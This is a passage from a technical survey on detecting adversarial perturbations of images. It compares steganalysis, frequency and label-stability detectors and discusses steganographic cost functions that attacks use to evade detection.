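A change that nobody can see may still be easy for a computer to find. For example, one of the oldest methods of steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures, writes every pixel value in binary and replaces the last digit with one bit of the message, so no value changes by more than one level. Suppose a photograph has 1,000 pixel values of 120 and 600 of 121, which differ only in the last binary digit. The message has about as many zeros as ones, so it leaves about 800 of each value. The same happens to 118 and 119 and to every other such pair. Ordinary photographs almost never have such even counts, so comparing the counts within each pair reveals that a message is hidden.

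Steganalysis is the search for hidden messages, and a steganalyser is a detector built for it. *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes its history as a contest. When steganographers learned to keep the counts of pixel values unchanged, steganalysts began to measure how neighbouring pixels relate to each other. They later used thousands of statistics at once, and then neural networks. A perturbation can therefore pass one test and fail another, so there is no single measure of how detectable it is.

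Like hiding a message in an image, adding an adversarial perturbation disturbs the relations between neighbouring pixels, although the perturbation carries no message. In 2018, two groups tried to detect adversarial images with methods from steganalysis.

### Detectors borrowed from steganalysis

*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) used one of the simplest methods, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. The prediction is half the sum of the four neighbours at the pixel's sides minus a quarter of the sum of the four at its corners. If all eight have a value of 100, the prediction is 200 − 100, or 100. An attack that raises only the middle pixel to 103 causes a prediction error of 3, but one that raises the whole patch by 3 causes no error.

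The detector takes a weighted average of these errors over the image. Each weight is proportional to $1/(5 + \sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the surrounding pixels. Errors in busy areas count less because pixels there are hard to predict anyway. An error counts 20 times as much where the variance is 0 as where it is 95.

Schöttle and colleagues tested the detector on MNIST digits that they had attacked with PGD under $L_\infty$. They set the threshold at the highest score of any of 50,000 ordinary training digits, and the detector raised no false alarms in their tests. The table shows the true positive rate for attacks on an ordinary network and on an adversarially trained one:

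| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 98.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |

Larger budgets made detection easier, but the budget alone did not determine the result. At a budget of 0.20, the detector caught every attack on the first network and almost none on the second. Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the second network changed more pixels and did so more evenly, which kept each pixel closer to the value predicted from its neighbours.

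The adversarially trained network classified most images with small perturbations correctly, and the detector caught those with large ones. Together they correctly classified or caught at least 96% of the images at every budget. However, grey specks stand out on the plain black backgrounds of MNIST digits, whereas photographs already contain noise.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, worked with photographs. They took up a remark by Goodfellow's group that adversarial attacks are "a sort of accidental steganography". They used two sets of statistics from steganalysis:

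- SPAM records the differences between neighbouring pixels along a line and how often each difference follows each pair of earlier ones. In the row 100, 101, 101, 103, subtracting each value from the one before gives −1, 0 and −2, which is one case of −2 following −1 and 0. SPAM considers only differences from −3 to 3, so there are $7^3 = 343$ combinations. It has one set of these for horizontal and vertical lines and another for diagonals, 686 numbers in all.
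- The Spatial Rich Model, or SRM, predicts each pixel in 45 different ways and counts the combinations of four neighbouring prediction errors. This gives 34,671 numbers.

A simple classifier then learns to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones by these numbers. Liu and colleagues trained it on 25,000 ImageNet photographs and their adversarial versions, and tested it on 10,000 others. The attacks targeted VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Each cell gives the true positive rate, followed by the false positive rate:

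| Attack | SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 94.3%, 5.1% | 97.9%, 2.4% | 98.1%, 1.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, 2 levels | 94.1%, 6.0% | 97.0%, 3.3% | 97.2%, 2.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.8%, 14.5% | 94.9%, 5.6% | 95.3%, 5.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 67.8%, 30.4% | 90.9%, 11.9% | 93.4%, 7.7% |

The enhanced version gives more weight to the pixels that an attack is most likely to change. To find them, the defender attacks the incoming image and notes where the gradients or the changes are largest. This also works if the image is already adversarial, because the resulting map of pixels is similar to the one for the original image.

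These results are for detectors trained on the attack they had to detect. Liu and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the attack could run several detectors side by side, but this would raise the false positive rate. Flagging every image that any of the four enhanced detectors flagged would give a rate between 7.7% and 17.5%, depending on how much their false positives overlap.

In the table, the attacks that search for small perturbations are the hardest to detect. This fits the common assumption that low distortion makes an attack harder to notice, but Liu and colleagues do not report the distortions needed to test it.

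### A cost for each pixel

Steganographers do not use norms to decide where to hide a message. They give each pixel value a steganographic cost, which is an estimate of how much changing it raises the risk of detection. If $\ell_i$ is the change to value $i$ in whole levels and $w_i(\ell_i)$ is its cost, the steganographic distortion is the sum

$$D(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(\ell_i).$$

An unchanged value has zero cost, a rise usually has the same cost as an equal fall, and larger changes have higher costs. Good coding methods for hiding a message at low cost already exist, and according to *Natias* (2024), a paper on steganography, research now focuses on designing the costs.

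HILL is a simple and widely used cost. It starts from the same prediction error that Schöttle and colleagues used, multiplied by four, and has four steps:

1. Compute the size of the error at each pixel.
2. Average it over a block of 3 by 3 pixels.
3. Take the reciprocal, so that a large average error gives a low cost.
4. Average the costs over a block of 15 by 15 pixels.

If the average in the second step is 2 in a smooth wall and 80 in a hedge, the third step gives costs of 0.5 and 0.0125. The last step spreads costs to nearby pixels, so a hedge pixel next to the wall has a higher cost than one in the middle of the hedge.

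MiPod starts from a statistical model. It treats the noise at each pixel as following a bell curve with variance $\sigma_i^2$, which it estimates from the surrounding area. A change of $\ell_i$ levels shifts the curve by that amount, and the shift is harder to detect if the curve is wide. The cost is

$$w_i(\ell_i) = \frac{\ell_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the noise in a photograph of a meadow has a standard deviation of 1 level in the sky and 10 levels in the grass. Changing one value by one level adds $1/1 = 1$ to the MiPod distortion in the sky and $1/100 = 0.01$ in the grass. A change of ten levels in the grass therefore adds as much as a change of one level in the sky. The square of 7,500 values from the previous section, with each value changed by eight levels, has a MiPod distortion of 480,000 in the sky and 4,800 in the grass, although its $L_2$ norm is 693 levels in both places.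 If the noise were the same everywhere, MiPod would rank perturbations exactly as the $L_2$ norm does.

HILL and MiPod treat each pixel change as independent of the others, so they give the same total cost to raising a whole patch by one level as to raising some of its pixels and lowering the rest by one level. But the first pattern preserves most differences between neighbouring pixels, while the second disturbs them.

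GINA is a rule for updating costs that takes this into account. It divides each of the three colour channels into four interleaved grids and processes the 12 grids in turn, starting with green. Once it has changed some values, it computes the average change around each remaining value, including changes in the other colours. It then divides the cost of changing that value in the same direction by nine and leaves the cost of the opposite change as it was. For example, if the values near a sky value have mostly gone up, the cost of raising it by one level falls from 1 to 0.11, while the cost of lowering it stays at 1.

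### The cheapest change that fools the classifier

In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020), Bonnet and colleagues used these costs to make adversarial images. The attack is a minimum-norm attack with the norm replaced by the steganographic distortion:

$$\min_\ell\ D(\ell) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\ell) < 0,$$

where $L$ is the log-probability of the true class minus that of the wrong class. The condition means that the classifier prefers the wrong class.

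A steganographer has a harder task than an attacker, because the changes must also encode a message. Each message requires different changes, which makes steganography random. An attacker has no message to encode, so they can use every change to fool the classifier.

The method adapts Bonnet and colleagues' way of rounding an ordinary attack's result, with $D$ in place of the squared $L_2$ norm. It minimises $D + \lambda L$, again using a linear estimate of $L$. With the MiPod cost, the best change to a single value has a short formula. If $g_i$ is the rate at which $L$ rises with that value, the minimum of $\ell_i^2/\sigma_i^2 + \lambda g_i \ell_i$ is at

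$$\ell_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda g_i \sigma_i^2.$$

If a sky value and a grass value have the same effect on the classifier, so that $\lambda g_i = -0.5$ for both, the formula gives a change of 0.25 levels in the sky value, which rounds to zero, and 25 levels in the grass value.

The method limits each change to the two or four whole numbers nearest to the change that the attack made, because the linear estimate is reliable only near the attack's result. If the attack raised both the sky value and the grass value by 0.3 levels, the two options are 0 and 1, and the four options are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The sky value then keeps its original level, and the grass value rises by 1 with two options and by 2 with four.

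Because of this restriction, the method does not find the lowest possible steganographic cost. The first attack is designed to keep the $L_2$ norm small, and the second stage can only adjust its result. An attack that minimized the steganographic cost from the start might find a perturbation with a lower cost.

### A third of the distortion, the same detection rate

Bonnet and colleagues used 18,000 ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 of them for testing. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, then a recent classifier, which labelled 82.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. They trained three steganalysers on 15,651 pairs of pictures, each an original and its FGSM version. Two used hand-designed statistics, SRM and a colour version of it. The third was SRNet, a neural network that avoids averaging neighbouring pixels, which would blur faint noise.

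They tested four attacks with at most 200 iterations each. DDN rounds its own images, and the 2020 rounding method turned the results of the others into whole pixel values. The last three columns give the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean $L_2$ norm, in levels | SRM | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89.7% | 286 | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
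| PGD | 88.0% | 84 | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.7% | 97 | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 83.2% | 186 | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

PGD needed less than a third of FGSM's distortion, but SRNet detected PGD images almost as often as FGSM images. The PGD perturbations were sparse. Every changed value differs from the original by at least one level, so a perturbation with a norm of 84 can change at most $84^2$, or 7,056, of the 150,528 values. SRNet detected them although its training included only FGSM images. An attacker using PGD had only a 5.9% chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet.

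Bonnet and colleagues could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' results with SRM, which performed much worse in the newer tests. They suggest that finer attacks or the rounding could explain the difference. Their perturbations were smaller, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.7 levels in the FGSM images, while Liu and colleagues' weakest FGSM attack moved values by two levels. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each attack.

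### More distortion, less detection

Bonnet and colleagues then took the PGD results and replaced the ordinary rounding with each of the steganographic costs:

| Second stage | Options per value | Mean $L_2$ norm, in levels | Colour SRM | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding method | 2 | 84 | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| HILL | 2 | 93 | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| HILL | 4 | 105 | 72.4% | 85.5% |
| MiPod | 2 | 100 | 74.9% | 84.0% |
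| MiPod | 4 | 114 | 72.0% | 82.6% |
| GINA | 2 | 168 | 5.4% | 44.2% |
| GINA | 4 | 232 | 3.8% | 20.7% |

The success rate against the classifier was about 88% in every row. Each cost increased the $L_2$ norm but reduced the number of images SRNet detected. GINA with four options nearly tripled the norm and cut SRNet's detection rate from 93% to 21%. Its norm of 232 is not far below FGSM's 286, yet SRNet detected 93.5% of the FGSM images. SRNet detected GINA least often of all the attacks in these results, although GINA's $L_2$ norm was among the largest.

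Most of the improvement came from making neighbouring changes agree. HILL and MiPod, which mainly move changes into noisy areas, lowered SRNet's detection rate by only 7 to 11 percentage points. The colour SRM detector failed against GINA, flagging 5.4% and 3.8% of the adversarial images, about as often as it flagged ordinary images.

Liu and colleagues had expected detectors based on hand-designed statistics to be safe from direct attack, because an attacker cannot follow a gradient through them as through a neural network. GINA succeeded without a gradient from any detector and needed only a general model of which changes are easy to notice.

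Bonnet and colleagues report that the attacker has a 69.9% chance of fooling both EfficientNet-b0 and SRNet. They attribute this figure to GINA with two options, but it matches the table's results for four options, where the classifier was wrong 88.2% of the time and SRNet missed 79.3% of the images. With two options the chance would be about 49%. PGD's failures also lower the 69.9% figure, so a stronger first attack might raise it.

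The results were similar on a version of EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial images. PGD succeeded less often, at 71.8%, and needed a larger norm of 112. SRNet nevertheless detected fewer of these images, 87.5% with ordinary rounding and 14.2% with GINA and four options, an attack with a mean norm of 243.

Bonnet and colleagues considered the extra distortion invisible, even in the two most distorted pictures that still fooled both EfficientNet-b0 and SRNet. They did not test this with viewers. A norm of 232 is a small root-mean-square change, about 0.6 levels, but GINA tends to produce even tints rather than grain, so it might affect smooth areas differently from ordinary noise.

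### Retraining the detector

SRNet was not trained on GINA images, which may partly explain its poor results. Bonnet and colleagues left retraining on such images to future work. Their follow-up, *Forensics Through Stega Glasses*, presented at the MMForWILD workshop in January 2021, more cautiously describes the perturbations as "less statistically detectable", where the first paper's abstract had called them undetectable.

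Steganographers have studied a related problem. They can add adversarial changes to a picture that contains a hidden message so that a steganalyser classifies it as ordinary. Tang and colleagues consider retraining on such pictures one of the steganalyst's best responses, along with switching to a steganalyser that the steganographer doesn't know. *Adaptive Spatial Steganography Based on Probability-Controlled Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that such pictures fool steganalysers that have not trained on them, but that retrained ones detect them easily. The paper proposes a version that controls the steganalyser's probability as well as its final answer, and reports that this improves security against retrained steganalysers too.

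These results do not apply directly to GINA. Such adversarial changes exploit the weaknesses of one steganalyser, which training can remove, whereas GINA is designed to leave less of a trace for any detector to find. Steganalysts also normally train their detectors on images made with the method they want to detect, and designers of such methods expect this. Retraining would probably raise SRNet's detection rate above 21%, but is less likely to restore it to 93%.

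### When the smallest perturbation is easier to catch

Besides looking for statistical traces, a defender can also add a little noise to an image, remove it with a filter and check whether the label changes. This can reveal an adversarial image because one just across the decision boundary may return to its true class after a slight disturbance. Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, combine this test with an SRM steganalyser and flag an image if either is positive. They trained the steganalyser on several attacks and attack strengths, using 7,000 ImageNet images, and tested it on 3,000 others with ResNet-18 as the target.

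The two tests have opposite weaknesses. Zeng and colleagues varied the confidence margin $\kappa$ in targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks from 0 to 20. As $\kappa$ rose, the perturbations grew and SRM detected more of them. But the images also lay further inside the wrong class, and the noise test detected fewer.

An attacker who knows about both tests therefore has to compromise. Zeng and colleagues treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses the margin $\kappa$ and the defender divides a total false positive rate of 3% between the tests. In the solution, the defender gives the whole allowance to SRM two-thirds of the time and to the noise test otherwise. The attacker sets $\kappa$ to 10 in 87% of cases and to 5 in the rest, but never to 0, which gives the smallest perturbations. The defender then detects 36% of the attacks, or 20% if it doesn't know which of four attack methods to expect.

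The other attacks were easier to detect. When the defender knew the method, the two tests detected 80% of iterated FGSM attacks at a total false positive rate of 6%. They detected 85% of attacks that shift pixels instead of changing their values, at a false positive rate of 3%. Zeng and colleagues did not use steganographic costs, so a larger margin always left a larger trace in their tests. An attacker who shaped the perturbation with GINA might pass the noise test with a large margin while leaving less of a trace for SRM to detect.

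The 2023 review *Deep Learning for Steganalysis of Diverse Data Types* lists detectors including ADNet, a 2022 neural network that finds adversarial images by combining steganalysis with an attention mechanism. *Natias* develops adversarial changes that help hide messages by disturbing a steganalyser's internal features instead of its final scores. The large attack comparisons from 2024 to 2026, AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers*, still rank attacks only by norms, so they don't show how the leading attacks would rank by steganographic cost.

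## Detection of attacks that ignore the detector

Most of the detection rates in the previous section are for detector-unaware attacks, which are designed only to produce a wrong label. Any trace they leave is a by-product, and other perturbations might fool the same classifier without leaving it. A high detection rate therefore describes only the images that one attack produces. It is also the best rate a defender can hope for, because an attacker who learns about the detector can still use the old attack if no other works better. Such rates are most relevant to defending against people who run public attack software unchanged, and they vary enormously from one attack to another.

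### A detector based on frequencies

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector that describes an image by its spatial frequencies. A Fourier transform writes each colour channel as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the image to alternation from one pixel to the next. The detector records only the strength of each wave, which gives 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, learns to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones using these numbers.

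The target was a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. The detector was trained separately for each attack:

| Attack | Adversarial images missed | Ordinary images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | 5% |
| PGD | 0% | 10% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 0% | 8% |
| DeepFool | 53% | 42% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 43% | 56% |

The last column is a calculation from the paper's F1 scores, since it doesn't list false positive rates. With equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ give

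$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{1 + t + f}.$$

The detector flagged 47% of DeepFool images and 42% of ordinary ones. For Carlini–Wagner, the rates were 57% and 56%. Flagging images at random would work about as well. A second version, which also used the network's internal feature maps, still missed 47% of DeepFool images and 41% of Carlini–Wagner images.

### Success under detection

Lorenz and colleagues compare attacks by their success rate under detection, which is the share of images that fool the classifier multiplied by the share of those that the detector misses. If an attack fools the classifier on half the images and the detector misses a fifth of these, its success rate under detection is 10%.

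The success rate under detection ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags every image reduces every attack's score to zero. In one test by Lorenz and colleagues, on ImageNet images of 128 by 128 pixels, a simpler detector caught every DeepFool image, but its F1 score was 66.67%, the same score it would get by flagging every image. They left the success rate under detection blank in that case.

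### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that AutoAttack at 8/255, the setting RobustBench uses, is unrealistically strong because a simple detector catches almost all of its images. An obvious reply is that a smaller budget would make the attack harder to detect. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, had already tried this with the image-only detector:

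| Budget | CIFAR-10: fooled classifier | Missed by detector | Success under detection | ImageNet: fooled classifier | Missed by detector | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 100% | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.7% | 43.6% |
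| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 46.7% | 5.8% | 96.9% | 42.0% | 40.7% |

On both datasets, the attack did best at 1/255, because larger budgets made it easier to detect and smaller ones fooled the classifier less often. The false positive rates, again calculated from F1 scores, make the detector look weaker than it does in the table. On ImageNet, the detector flagged 29% of ordinary images at 8/255. At 2/255 it flagged 67% of them, close to the 72% of adversarial images it caught.

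A fixed-budget attack applies the same limit to every image, which is more than some images need and too little for others. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner fit the perturbation to each image, which gives them an advantage on CIFAR-10. In the 2022 paper, AutoAttack's best success rate under detection on CIFAR-10 was 14.9%, compared with 53.3% for DeepFool. But on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, AutoAttack reached 48.8% with a limit of 1/255, about the same as Carlini–Wagner's 48.3%. The paper's claim that other attacks beat AutoAttack even at its best budget therefore doesn't hold in every test.

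The four attacks within AutoAttack also differ in how easily they are detected. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a simple image-only detector had F1 scores of 94% and 91% for the two versions of APGD, 64% for Square Attack and 60% for FAB, the minimum-norm attack. Flagging images by coin toss would give 50%. AutoAttack runs FAB only on images on which APGD failed, so nearly all of AutoAttack's output on an undefended network probably comes from APGD.

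None of this shows that successful perturbations within 8/255 are easy to detect. An image that AutoAttack makes at 1/255 also lies within the 8/255 budget, and the CIFAR-10 detector missed 23% of those images. RobustBench is meant to test whether any image within the budget fools the classifier, and detecting APGD's usual output does not establish that. The objection is stronger as a warning against reading robust accuracy as the chance that an off-the-shelf attack would get past a system with a detector.

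Lorenz and colleagues also argue against generalising from CIFAR-10 to larger pictures. On ImageNet pictures 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide, the image-only detector missed 11%, 4.3% and 0.7% of AutoAttack images at 8/255. But it missed 53%, 48% and 52% of DeepFool images at the same sizes, so larger pictures did not help it detect minimum-norm attacks.

### Why steganalysers did better

The best steganalysers in the previous section detected over 90% of the images from low-distortion attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

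Resolution is one possible explanation, since steganalysts used full-sized photographs, but two results count against it. The Fourier detector's results for DeepFool were no better at 128 pixels than at 32, and another detector did work on small pictures. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small network to the middle or later layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to recognise adversarial images. Tested on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, it was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. The attacks included DeepFool, which Metzen and colleagues considered one of the strongest.

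Rounding could also affect detection. The SRNet tests used whole-number pixel values. Without rounding, a minimum-norm attack can spread changes smaller than one level over the image, and these may be harder to detect. Lorenz et al. (2021) mention rounding only to explain that budgets below half a level are unrealistic.

The design of the detector and the amount of training data seem more important. SRM examines prediction errors, which leave out most of the picture's content. Fourier magnitudes still contain that content and vary so much between photographs that a faint perturbation barely stands out. The Fourier detector was also trained on only about 1,200 adversarial images per attack, while Metzen and colleagues used 45,000 and the SRM detector used 25,000. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, but the near-chance results for DeepFool more likely reflect a weak detector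 than an undetectable attack.

### Training at one budget, testing at another

A detector trained on large perturbations may not recognise small ones. Metzen and colleagues trained detectors on CIFAR-10 attacks with $L_\infty$ budgets of one to four levels out of 255, and $L_2$ budgets of 20 to 80 levels, and tested each detector at the other budgets. The detectors generalised reasonably well from small budgets to large ones, but poorly from large to small.

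A detector that learns a threshold from small perturbations should also catch large ones, but one trained on large perturbations may miss small ones. Suppose a suspicion score averages 1 for ordinary images, 2 for small perturbations and 5 for large ones. Training on large perturbations might put the threshold at 3, which misses the small ones, while training on small perturbations might put it at 1.5, which catches both. A high detection rate at 8/255 is therefore little evidence of how well a detector trained only at 8/255 catches minimum-norm attacks.

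Training on small perturbations can also fail. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on an iterative $L_2$ attack with a budget of 400 levels (a root-mean-square change of about one level) did no better than chance. A detector trained with a budget of 1,200 levels was right 78% of the time on the same small perturbations, so they were detectable even though training on them had failed.

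A detector trained on one attack can also do poorly on another. On the ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM was right 61% of the time on $L_2$ DeepFool images, while one trained on $L_2$ DeepFool was right 84% of the time on FGSM images. Training on the attack with the smallest perturbations does not always fix this. On CIFAR-10, the detectors trained on DeepFool did not work well against other attacks.

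### Same size, different pattern

Two perturbations of the same size can leave very different traces. Corbino (2026), in *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations*, shows this with a detector that needs no training. It computes roughly

$$T = \frac{\text{sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels}}{\text{sum of squared pixel values}}$$

and flags an image if $T$ is too high. "Mimetic" refers to the way it computes the differences, which is as accurate at the edges of the picture as in the middle.

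Corbino tested three perturbations of one photograph of peppers, each with a maximum change of 16 levels. FGSM raised $T$ to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its original value, depending on the version of the formula, and PGD about doubled it. A smooth wave pattern left $T$ within 1% of the original. FGSM often raises one pixel by 16 levels and lowers the next by 16, which changes the difference between them by 32. The smooth pattern changes the difference between neighbours by less than one level.

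The demonstration is limited to a single photograph, which is not enough to estimate a false positive rate. Even without an attack, a picture of grass has a higher $T$ than a picture of sky. The budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet. The three perturbations are equal in size only under $L_\infty$, since the wave pattern's $L_2$ norm is about half that of FGSM. The wave pattern was meant only to test what the detector responds to, not to serve as an attack.

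A much larger comparison supports the same point. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, attacked CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with text descriptions, and tested eight detectors on the same 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Every attack had an $L_\infty$ budget of 3/255. The table gives the true positive rates of four detectors:

| Detector | False positive rate | PGD, 40 steps | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit differences | AutoAttack |
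|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.053% | 13.8% | 0.1% | 53.9% | 0.3% |
| CSR | 0.099% | 76.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 99.0% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

The two versions of APGD differ only in the loss, but CSR detected nearly all the images from one and fewer than a fifth from the other. Defend-CLIP, which checks how much an image's features change when noise is added, was weak against the version that CSR detected well. Cross-entropy rewards confident mistakes, so it probably produces images that are less sensitive to noise.

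VoteAlign, Wan and Yang's own detector, averages three suspicion scores based on CLIP's internal features. If the average is above a threshold set on 50,000 ordinary images, a second classifier must confirm the alarm. This step removed 62% of the false alarms produced by the averaged score and hardly increased the number of missed attacks.

The results are excellent but cover a narrow range of attacks. Besides the four in the table, Wan and Yang tested only PGD with 100 steps, again at 3/255. VoteAlign was also trained on PGD images at that budget. The comparison leaves out DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and all smaller budgets, so it doesn't show whether VoteAlign would catch minimal perturbations.

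### Images just across the boundary

The detectors described so far look for traces of a perturbation. Other detectors, such as the noise test that Zeng and colleagues combined with SRM, check how stable the label is. They can catch the smallest perturbations most easily, because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, where the label is unstable.

For a linear boundary, the probability that noise restores the true label is easy to calculate. If an image lies a distance $d$ past the boundary and the detector adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, the label flips back with probability

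$$\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.02$, an image 0.01 past the boundary flips back 31% of the time. For an image 0.1 past it, the chance is about three in ten million. An ordinary image 0.2 from the boundary would practically never change.

Feature squeezing is a similar test that reduces the number of colour levels or smooths the image, then checks how much the classifier's output changes. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) quotes CIFAR-10 results in which feature squeezing caught 100% of $L_2$ Carlini–Wagner images but only 55% of PGD images, at a false positive rate below 5%.

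A more recent test covers part of the image instead of adding noise. In *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) slide a small dark square across a CIFAR-10 image, classify it at each position, and average the entropy of the class probabilities. With two classes, the entropy is 0.14 bits if the classifier gives one class a probability of 98%, and 0.97 bits if it gives one class 60%. A high average suggests an adversarial image. With a square of 3 by 3 pixels, the test was right 96.5% of the time on JSMA, an attack that changes few pixels, 91.5% on DeepFool, 71% on PGD, and 60.5% on BIM, an iterated version of FGSM. These figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack.

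These results reverse the order that the Fourier detector found:

| Detector, on CIFAR-10 | Fixed-budget attack: caught, false alarms | Minimum-norm attack: caught, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier, image only | AutoAttack: 100%, 8% | DeepFool: 47%, 42% |
| Feature squeezing | PGD: 55%, under 5% | Carlini–Wagner: 100%, under 5% |
| Sliding square | PGD: 70%, 28% | DeepFool: 89%, 6% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise test | PGD: 95.0%, 0.8% | Carlini–Wagner: 91.6%, 4.8% |

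Roth and colleagues' test, in the last row, is an exception because it does not require the label to change. It adds noise many times and measures whether another class's score rises, on average, relative to the predicted class's score. If the scores are 12 for "cup" and 10 for "detergent", and noise changes them to 11 and 10.8, the label is still "cup" but the lead has shrunk from 2 to 0.2. The test flags the image if this shift is unusually large for that pair of classes. It can therefore catch images well past the boundary, and on ImageNet networks it detected over 99% of PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that later work exposed flaws in the test when the attacker knew about it.

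Roth and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest explanation, that adversarial images are detectable because they lie close to a decision boundary. Their adversarial images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary in $L_2$ distance, slightly farther than the 0.27 for ordinary images, and adding noise usually did not restore the true label. But these images came from PGD with a fixed budget, and the boundary lay on average only 43% of the way from the original to the adversarial image. The measurements therefore rule out this explanation for those images, but they don't apply to attacks that stop at the boundary.

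If an attack has a larger budget, it can go deeper into the wrong class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, tried to catch such images as well by combining two tests:

1. Add noise and measure how much the class probabilities change. A large change is suspicious.
2. Attack the image again and count the steps needed to change its label. A large number is suspicious, because ordinary photographs are usually close to the boundary of some other class.

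An image just past the boundary tends to fail the first test, and one deep inside the wrong class tends to fail the second. At a false positive rate of 5% on ImageNet, the two tests together caught 98.1% of detector-unaware attacks that used the Carlini–Wagner loss with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03, but only 57.0% when the budget was 0.1. For PGD, the same increase in budget lowered the detection rate from 97.6% to 89.6%. Larger perturbations were therefore harder to detect, the opposite of the Fourier results. The second test is slow, and checking an ordinary ImageNet picture took about five seconds in total.

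The name "Carlini–Wagner" can be misleading in such comparisons. Yu and colleagues used that attack's loss but allowed any perturbation within a fixed budget, instead of searching for the smallest one. Feature squeezing, which detected every minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner image in the CIFAR-10 results above, detected only 30.4% of these ImageNet attacks at a budget of 0.03 and 1.4% at 0.1. The datasets differ, but an attack that goes well past the boundary can be expected to pass a stability test more often.

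### How many alarms are correct

As in the website example in the first section, most of a detector's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of all images is adversarial, the share of flagged images that really are adversarial is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

SRNet detects 93.3% of PGD attacks with a 5% false positive rate. If one image in 1,000 were a PGD attack, fewer than 2% of the images SRNet flagged would be attacks. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change that share. For half of the flagged images to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

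VoteAlign flagged 27 of 100,000 ordinary images and caught 99.97% of the 40-step PGD attacks. At those rates, about 79% of its flags would be correct if one image in 1,000 were an attack, but under 4% would be correct if one in 100,000 were.

Small tests can't establish such low false positive rates. Li and colleagues' percentages correspond to 100 ordinary images per attack, so a single false alarm raises the rate by one percentage point. A detector with no false alarms on 100 images could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 3%.

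The false positive rate can also change when the ordinary images do. In one test, Wan and Yang set the thresholds on ImageNet photographs, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.5%, and then used the detectors on 2,000 satellite pictures. VoteAlign flagged none of them, but another detector, GeoLID, flagged 57%. Setting GeoLID's threshold on satellite pictures reduced its false positive rate to 0.2%, but also reduced its detection rate from 84% to 29%.

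## The extra distortion needed to pass a known detector

A detection rate for one attack doesn't show how much harder a detector makes the attacker's task. A stricter measure is how much the smallest working perturbation grows when the image must pass the detector too. If $s(x)$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\tau$ is the threshold above which it flags an image, the joint problem is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_c f_c(x+\delta) \ne y, \quad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

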